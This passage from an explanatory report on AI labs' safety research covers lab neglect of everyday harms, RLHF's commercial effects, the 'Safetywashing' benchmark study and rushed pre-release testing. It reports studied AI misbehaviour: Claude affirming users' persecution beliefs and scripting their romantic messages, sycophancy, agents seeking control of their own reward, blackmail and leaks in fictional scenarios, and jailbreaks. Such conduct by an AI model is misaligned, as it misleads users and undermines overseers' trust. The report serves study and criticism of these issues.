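Some figures in the text of *Real-World Gaps* differ from those in its tables. The text gives 57 university papers on medicine, but the table has 53. The text also puts the overall ratio at 2.5, which fits only the papers outside safety research (3,140 to 1,272). It describes the gap for misinformation and medicine as "3 or 5 times", but the table gives about 6 or 7 before adjustment and between 2.5 and 3 after it. The table's rows add up to 220 university papers and 70 company papers, while the text gives 217 and 67, perhaps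 because a few papers matched two lists of keywords. These differences don't change the overall finding, but the table is the better source for the ratios.

The numbers are small. The five companies published 67 papers on these subjects over more than five years, and would have published about 26 more if they had matched the universities' 6%.

### Do labs report less on everyday harms than they used to?

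The keyword counts are totals for the whole period, so they cannot show whether the labs' interest rose or fell. Strauss and colleagues find that company papers on alignment and testing multiplied, but a subject's share of a growing field can shrink even if no researchers leave it. Their data also suggest that companies published less of everything after 2023, with the largest drop at Google DeepMind, and the counts leave out any research that the labs did not publish.

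The reports that companies issue with new models offer better evidence of a decline. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 of these reports from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1, a test result with little explanation got 2, and a result detailed enough to interpret got 3.

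The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The score for bias dropped from 1.0 in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.23 a year later, then recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. Each quarter covers a different set of companies and sometimes only a handful of models, so these changes are partly due to chance. But Reuel and colleagues followed individual companies from one release to the next and found the same decline. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest one.

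A low score means that a company published little, though it may have tested more. Outsiders supplied some of the missing information. In 248 sources published after the models' release, most of them by independent researchers, third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for the companies' own. But nobody outside a company can work out how many people labelled its data or what it paid them, and only 8% of the companies' reports mentioned this labour.

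### Commercial pressure or fear of extinction?

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the ideas behind existential risk. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its product misleads patients, because a regulator or a plaintiff might use that evidence against it. People who fear a runaway AI see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study it in the laboratory before release. Either motive would produce more papers on alignment and fewer on misinformation, so the number of papers on each topic is not evidence for one motive over the other.

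A breakdown by company would help, since Anthropic's staff worry far more about extinction than Meta's do, but Strauss and colleagues don't give one for the eight risky subjects. Overall, Google DeepMind (which here includes the rest of Google) wrote 63% of the company papers, while Anthropic and OpenAI together wrote 8%. The 4% figure is therefore mostly about Google and is very weak evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that critics have most in mind.

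This explanation also fits the universities poorly. They have no chatbot to protect, yet 94% of their papers ignored the same subjects. Strauss and colleagues reply that existential-risk ideas spread to universities too, through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a simpler reason, that academics cannot see the records of how people use AI products. A researcher who can download a model but cannot see its users' conversations will naturally study the model.

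The companies also gave safety and reliability a larger share of their papers, 16% (nearly 17% according to the tables) against the universities' 12%. At the universities' rate, they would have published about 187 safety papers, but they published 255. Even if safety research displaced all 26 "missing" papers on risky subjects, most of the 68 extra safety papers must have displaced something else or added to the total. This estimate is rough because some papers belong to both groups, but safety research doesn't seem to have grown mainly at the expense of research on everyday harms.

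Commercial incentives explain the details better. Companies did unusually well on accuracy, and a chatbot that invents facts is hard to sell. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One, at a for-profit company, said that it downplayed bias because of the "current political climate". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. None of the reasons in the study is a preference for preventing catastrophe. Ten people are a small sample, though, and an employee might not notice that a lab had given a post to a catastrophic-risk researcher instead of someone who would work on bias.

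Their scores also allow a rough comparison between companies. On bias, Google averaged 2.0, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47, Anthropic 1.22 and the French company Mistral 0.27. Meta and OpenAI scored almost the same, whereas Meta should be well ahead if fear of extinction displaced work on bias.

Some of the neglect may come from the difficulty of the work. One interviewee said that bias depends on context and lacks good tests, while hate speech and other offensive content, which companies report on most, are easier to define and measure. Roytburg and Miller describe a similar complaint from engineers, who can rarely work out from calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. Engineers at the labs may therefore choose alignment problems because those are stated in a form they can work on.

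### Which safety research the labs prefer

An earlier survey suggests that the labs do not concentrate on the dangers most closely tied to extinction, though one would expect them to if fear of extinction set their agenda. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse.

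Of these papers, 39% were about training models with human feedback and 24% about interpretability. Only 4% dealt with models' tendency to seek power, which is central to most stories of AI takeover. A single paper, or 1%, built a deliberately misaligned model to study, and none was about keeping control of a model that developers already distrust. (DeepMind's later work on monitoring models' written reasoning helps fill that last gap.)

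Delaney and colleagues also asked how much each kind of research helps a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Research on power-seeking scores badly on all three, because the danger lies mostly in the future, laws can't easily forbid an AI system to seek power, and a less ambitious AI agent may be less useful to customers. Human feedback, by contrast, makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful.

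This is some evidence that commercial interests shape even the research meant to prevent catastrophe. It isn't conclusive, because work on human feedback includes methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, which researchers worried about catastrophe value regardless of commercial use. The work on interpretability is evidence that ideas also have some influence on what a lab studies. Its commercial benefits are indirect, yet Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers on it, which Delaney and colleagues think may reflect the company's values and history.

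Delaney and colleagues left research on systems already in use out of their survey from the start, so critics who want to show that labs ignore present harms cannot use it as evidence.

### Who decides what counts as safety

That exclusion is reasonable for a study of catastrophe, but it is also an example of what the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, objected to in an editorial in *Science*. They asked on whose terms AI should be safe. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the society around it. A chatbot that is harmless to an accountant drafting emails may be dangerous to a lonely teenager, and testing the chatbot alone would not reveal the difference.

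If they are right, existential-risk ideas could narrow the labs' research without anyone deciding to neglect present harms, because a lab that defines safety as a property of the model would see a study of lonely teenagers as someone else's job.

Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 between safety researchers, including lab staff, and researchers on fairness and accountability. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports an argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT that uses mathematics from the safety field. Suppose a developer trains a system to maximise a score that leaves out something you care about. Under fairly mild assumptions, a powerful enough system will keep sacrificing that thing to raise the score, until you are worse off than if nobody had built the system. Hadfield-Menell argued that the same applies to groups of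 people, so if a lab leaves a group's concerns out of training, the system will eventually harm that group as well as failing to benefit it. Some of the audience replied that real concerns often overlap, in which case serving one group may protect another.

Lab employees at the meeting were already working on this. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a model. A model that Anthropic trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias. Google DeepMind staff had held focus groups with women and with African American, Latino and Southeast Asian American people, whose rules also differed from the developers'. Participants questioned whether a private company should run such exercises at all, which is a fair concern about power but a different complaint from saying that the labs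 neglect everyday harms.

Outside the labs, safety research has not replaced ethics research. Among the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected for 2020 to 2025, 2,959 were purely about ethics, 2,874 purely about safety and 609 about both. The two fields are somewhat separate. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer links of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure is 52.9% with random labels, so most of that fragility is typical of research networks. The study covers conference authors in general, so it can't show how a lab divides its staff.

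### What the labs have published since March 2025

Strauss and colleagues found no paper on people becoming addicted to AI or forming relationships with it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published one almost as soon as the period ended, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran automated checks on more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar feelings, surveyed over 4,000 users, and had 981 people use different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days.

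Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group accounted for much of the emotional conversation. The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported socialising less. This is a correlation, so they may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already lonely. Once Phang and colleagues controlled for time spent, voice conversations were associated with better well-being than text, but longer use was associated with worse well-being.

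OpenAI then turned to mental health. According to Platformer, it estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, or about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to change ChatGPT's replies, and that this reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%, on a test and standard OpenAI chose itself. It also created new test sets for emotional reliance, and later models will be tested on them too. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published that February, says the company had added parental controls and was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact.

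Anthropic's main contribution is less flattering to its product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or let Claude make a personal decision. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that someone was persecuting them. In others, it scripted whole romantic exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and users seem to have sent the messages word for word. A few later regretted it, commonly with remarks like "it wasn't me".

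Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But moderate and severe cases became more frequent in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This finding is inconvenient for a lab to publish because it suggests that training models purely to win approval might make the problem worse.

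Concern about existential risk also seems to have led to this study of an everyday harm, rather than crowding such research out. Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to "gradual disempowerment", a scenario in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over more of their work. They think that when people let a chatbot think for them, this may be an early stage of that process. Mrinank Sharma, the lead researcher, had also led a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Strauss and colleagues list that study among the few good examples of company research on real use.

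All of this work depends on records that only the companies hold. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples and letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements. Companies that take part would get legal protection. Without such access, an outsider can't check whether the 0.07% figure is right or whether OpenAI looked for the harms it least wanted to find.

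### Where the ethics work sits now

The labs have also reorganized the people who do this research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic formed the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 under its co-founder Jack Clark. It combines three teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking; the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use Claude; and a team of economists who study work, productivity and economic opportunity. It started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

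Anthropic described the change as an expansion of all three teams. Combining them could help if studies of how people rely on Claude inform the tests for manipulation, or it could leave the social scientists competing with the hackers for one budget. Anthropic did not close its present-harms team to make room for work on catastrophic risks, which makes this case very different from Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru in 2020.

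The institute's plans, as The Decoder lists them, cover jobs, misuse, the values that AI systems express and human control over AI that improves itself. That list does not include the people who label training data or those who live beside data centres. Most of the labs' newer work on everyday harm, like the studies of emotional reliance, concerns their own users, who can cancel a subscription or sue. In the reports that Reuel and colleagues scored, Anthropic averaged 1.33 out of 3 for offensive content and zero for environmental impact and the treatment of data workers.

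## When alignment research improves the product

Customers avoid a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults people, so a lab has reason to pay for some safety research even if nobody there fears a catastrophe. Critics infer that much in-house safety work is really commercial work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has remarked that it can make models easier to ship.

The mild form of this charge is that labs take credit for safety when they are really developing products. A more serious form is that the research adds to the danger, because better products bring in money that speeds up work on making models more capable. Critics who make either charge usually start with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training with human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' survey of the labs' safety papers, and it helped turn language models into chatbots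 that people wanted to use.

### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Such a model writes fluently, but it may follow a question with five more questions, because web pages sometimes do. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers build one out of people's judgments:

1. *People compare answers.* The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
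2. *A reward model learns their preferences.* This second model gives any answer a score. Developers train it on the comparisons until the answers people preferred tend to score higher.
3. *The language model trains against the reward model.* It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the usual version, the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

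chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. They also subtract a penalty from the score when the language model moves too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model can start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

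The method rewards answers that look good to the people comparing them. A confident wrong answer can beat an honest "I don't know", and people who cannot follow a long program cannot tell whether it hides something harmful.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that he had written about RLHF in 2015 and planned to try it with simulated feedback when he joined OpenAI full time in 2017. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead. In a paper published that year, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked more like one.

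Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble with very capable systems, because people would struggle to evaluate their actions. He wanted a working version as a base for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply human feedback to language models. Christiano later took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Others at OpenAI then deployed it. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

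This history makes it hard to believe that RLHF began as a commercial project in disguise. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with no chatbot to sell, and Christiano's reasons were already on record. But the history doesn't show that the work made AI safer overall, and Christiano's post started a long argument about whether it did.

### Days, weeks or months

Christiano guessed that in 2017–2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and that his work brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought the effect was this small mainly because other methods work nearly as well, especially imitation, in which a model learns to copy good answers, and because somebody else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

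In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought the figure unreasonable until he learned that the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He was willing to accept an effect equal to 2% to 5% of the total.

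They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano's overall estimate was 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was going more directly into general intelligence and more companies had joined the race.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of its impact, which would be 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained by imitating highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and he considered the RLHF model only modestly better. The critic pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which was notoriously aggressive and which outsiders guessed had been trained without RLHF. Another commenter replied that it looked badly trained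 even for a model built on imitation, because it repeated itself in ways that older models did not. None of them knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the example is weak evidence for either view.

A different commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that having a method sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That answers the objection, but timing matters for the harms too. If early RLHF gave safety researchers a head start, it may have given product teams one as well.

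### When the model obeys and the danger grows

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks alignment research can do harm even when it succeeds. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the destructive power it would give to whoever controls it. A well-aligned model refuses to design a pathogen, but somebody else can train a model that will. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to a person trying to produce a pandemic virus.

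Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers, governments and journalists want polite and obedient models, and the resulting products attract the money that builds more powerful models. There is no such demand for other protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or building institutions able to govern the technology. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

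The argument is strongest for models that anyone can download and retrain, and weaker where a few companies keep control of the most capable systems, because those systems' refusals then protect people for longer. Nielsen also accepts that control over superintelligence may be necessary and admits he doesn't know what would work instead. His case against the researchers therefore depends on whether companies would have made their models presentable without their help. Christiano and his critics disagreed about much the same question.

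### The "Safetywashing" study

When a lab reports a better score on a safety benchmark, the model may have become safer in some distinct way, or it may just have become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on dozens of models in *Safetywashing* (2024). Several of these researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns about extinction risk, so the criticism came from inside the field.

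What they wanted to find was differential safety progress, meaning an improvement in safety beyond what general gains in ability would bring. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate just because its scores were more spread out.
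3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most from model to model. That sum is the model's capabilities score. It captured 71% of all the variation, and ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model.
4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

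Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is +1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides newer data for a small example. It lists scores for six OpenAI models and three of Meta's Llama models on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and on AgentHarm, which checks whether a model carries out harmful tasks. The example uses GPQA in place of the capabilities score.

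| Model | GPQA (%) | Rank | AgentHarm safety | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 1 | 0.77 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 3 | 0.51 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 4 | 0.47 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 5 | 0.42 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0 | 6 | 0.39 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7 | 7 | 0.78 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 8 | 0.31 | 9 | 1 |
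| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 9 | 0.89 | 1 | 64 |

The squared differences add up to 114. With nine models, the correlation is:

1 − (6 × 114) ÷ (9 × (9² − 1)) = 1 − 684 ÷ 720 = 0.05

So ability and safety look unrelated across these nine models taken together. But the six OpenAI models rank in the same order on both tests, a correlation of +1, and the three Llama models rank in exactly the opposite order, a correlation of −1. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the smallest Llama model may have scored so well partly because it tried harmful tasks and failed.

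### Which safety benchmarks rose with capabilities

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people or AI judges prefer the answers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
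| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | Three jailbreak tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
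| Avoiding ruthless conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose strongly with capabilities. Most of those scores also rose with the amount of computing power used in training, so a lab could have improved its "safety" scores just by building a larger model. These benchmarks included the usual tests of alignment. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they also flattered users more and knew more that could help somebody build a weapon.

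Whether a benchmark measures safety can depend on which of its questions are used. BBQ, a test of bias, has ambiguous questions, where the fair answer is that the text doesn't say, and unambiguous ones, where the text contains the answer. The unambiguous questions mostly test reading, and scores on them correlate with capabilities at 0.77. BBQ's makers included them only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

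Measurements of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, depend just as much on the formula. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another that is right 95% of the time but always states 85% gets a better score, about 0.06, despite being worse calibrated. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

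They suggest three ways in which capability research comes to pass for safety research:

- *Safety by association.* People assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety.
- *Public relations.* Companies report safety scores that rise with capabilities in order to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators.
- *Grant applications.* Researchers describe capability work as safety work because funders pay for safety.

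Only the second is mainly about companies, and the first doesn't require dishonesty. Ren and colleagues didn't count how often each occurs. They also describe a harsher argument, that "alignment" in practice means "business alignment", or fitting a model to people's preferences about tasks such as summarising documents and completing code. They list this among the intuitive arguments that they think nobody should rely on without data. Their own data support part of it, since scores on the benchmarks that reward pleasing answers mostly rise with a model's ability.

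### Objections to the method

A property can improve as models become more capable and still be a real safety property. For example, a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, which makes patients safer. Ren and colleagues reply that general progress will probably fix such problems, so safety researchers should work on those that persist or get worse as models grow. That is good advice about priorities, but the improvement in safety is still real.

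The study also compares finished models, whereas a safety researcher usually changes one model and tests it before and after. If a new method makes a model more truthful without making it more capable, that is differential progress, even when measured with TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues know this, but they argue that once a benchmark becomes popular, people soon ignore rules about separating safety gains from capability gains. Comparing finished models also reveals little about RLHF itself. The study's closest comparison is between chat models and the raw models that developers build them from. Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models, but their training includes more than RLHF.

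The verdict on research into supervising AI seems too harsh. GPQA and QuALITY are sets of hard questions, so a model's accuracy on them reflects its ability. Supervision experiments use such questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get the truth from a model that does, which the model's accuracy alone doesn't measure.

Treating a strongly negative correlation with capabilities as reassuring is also questionable. WMDP scores track capabilities almost as closely as QuALITY scores do, but in the opposite direction, so a lab could improve its WMDP score by making a model worse at everything.

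Finally, the sample had only 26 chat models. Eight were from one Qwen family, and none were from Anthropic or OpenAI. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.33 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so it is unclear whether a benchmark such as Discrim-Eval belongs in the "low" group.

### What later studies found

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark a year earlier. This use of the rating lends some support to their complaint that alignment benchmarks can end up measuring general capability.

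Safety benchmarks that don't track capabilities don't necessarily all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the "Safetywashing" data and found that many of these benchmarks barely correlated with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests.

Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that small samples and scoring rules can both mislead. Across seven models, those that raised fewer false alarms about other agents' behaviour also seemed to refuse fewer harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did, always answering "unsafe" scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

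More knowledgeable models were better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues enlarged the sample to 40 models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16. They also found that models from different companies could have similar knowledge scores but quite different safety scores. This suggests that safety depends on what a company does to its models as well as on how capable they are, though the data cannot show which practices made the difference.

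Even a safety score that is independent of capabilities may be a poor measure of harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also far more common in a large set of real conversations. By that formula, the model would comply with about 11 requests about self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content per million queries. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, but it doesn't follow from their formula.) A lab that halved its model's self-harm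 failures would improve its benchmark score but barely change the total number of failures, although those few failures could be the worst ones.

### Does a safety method have to be useful?

Defenders of the labs' research reply that nobody will adopt a safety method that makes a model worse at its job. A method that also improves the product can spread to companies that aren't worried about human extinction, and a lab will keep using it after the researchers who invented it have left. Sometimes the same change makes a product both safer and more useful, as when a developer stops an AI agent from deleting the wrong files.

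Christiano adds that basic methods help researchers develop harder ones. They cannot study how a model might mislead the people who evaluate it until they have trained models on people's evaluations. He also thinks sceptics take theoretical arguments about future failures too seriously when nobody has built the system to test them.

This is a good defence of having developed RLHF, but a weaker one of assigning safety staff to improve it now, because product teams have their own reasons to do that. Safety staff can add more by working on problems that no customer is paying to solve, such as how to keep control of a model that developers distrust. Christiano himself rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He favours work on failures too rare to show up in ordinary training, answers that human supervisors cannot easily check, and cases where a model appears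 to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

A chatbot can also seem useful but be unsafe when people like what is bad for them, as Claude's users did in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. A lab gives better evidence of its commitment to safety by reducing flattery and accepting lower ratings than by making its chatbot more helpful.

### When the reply fails

A useful method still makes the world more dangerous if it speeds up development by more than it reduces the danger. One can write the balance as:

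net benefit = reduction in risk − (weeks of acceleration × risk that each extra week of preparation would have removed)

Suppose that each extra week before dangerously capable AI arrives would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. (This number is invented, and nobody knows the real one.) A method that makes such AI arrive 4 weeks sooner, the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT, would then have to cut the risk by more than 0.2 points to be worth having. At 16 weeks, the top of his critic's range, the cut would have to exceed 0.8 points. Neither estimate alone therefore proves whether RLHF did good or harm.

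How much the lost weeks matter depends largely on what people would have done with them. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, so he thinks losing a week early on matters fairly little. He also thinks that holding back a useful method would only make progress faster later. Nielsen worries more about governments and other institutions, which need years to adapt and aren't helped by a more polite chatbot. If he is right, losing those weeks does serious harm, and alignment research inside a company can't make up for it.

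Research on catastrophic risk can fail the same test. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined two researchers who want to show that an AI agent will behave well until it can seize control of its own reward. To produce this behavior, they reward the agent for exploring its surroundings. They succeed, but they also show other developers that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable. Whether the experiment was worth doing depends on how much the warning helps, how new the training method is, and whether they had to publish it.

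## When safety findings meet release dates

A warning from a safety researcher helps only if somebody acts on it, and acting on it can cost a lab a launch. To prove a charge of subordination in a particular case, a critic needs evidence of three things:

1. Somebody made a safety finding or raised an objection before the decision.
2. The finding or objection called for a delay or some other change.
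3. Managers overrode it for commercial reasons.

The first requirement guards against hindsight, since an accident after a launch doesn't prove that anyone predicted it. The second separates a request from a general worry. The third is usually the hardest to establish, because managers also overrule researchers they think are wrong, and sometimes the managers are right to do so. Commercial reasons include fear of falling behind a competitor as well as the desire for revenue.

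### The promised 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

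OpenAI made the promise publicly, but the evidence that it broke the promise is testimony. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that it never received close to the promised 20%. Leike also said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. If these accounts are accurate, the refused requests meet the first two parts of the test. The evidence on motive is mostly Leike's remark about products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't dispute the remark. He replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

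The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the same chips would fall from 20% of it to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. In May 2024, OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver, but dissolving the team made that argument much weaker. Other teams took over some of the research, and some of the chips may have gone with it. Only OpenAI's allocation records could show how much computing power the work received.

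A safety team without computer chips produces fewer findings for anyone to override. A lab can also weaken findings after researchers have made them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what those colleagues could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Applying the test to his complaint would require a draft of a particular paper, the changes those staff asked for and their reasons.

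### Testing to a deadline

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week to keep a launch date in May. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI employee who worked on the tests agreed the schedule had been tight but considered the testing sufficient. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

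On this evidence, the GPT-4o case does not meet the first part of the test, because the testers apparently found no danger that called for a delay. The complaint is that they had too little time to find one. That can be as serious as ignoring a result, but it is harder to prove, since nobody knows what longer testing would have found.

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI now gave some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably lets testers check for known dangers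 faster, but it helps less with a danger nobody has thought of, which a tester may discover only after weeks of using the model.

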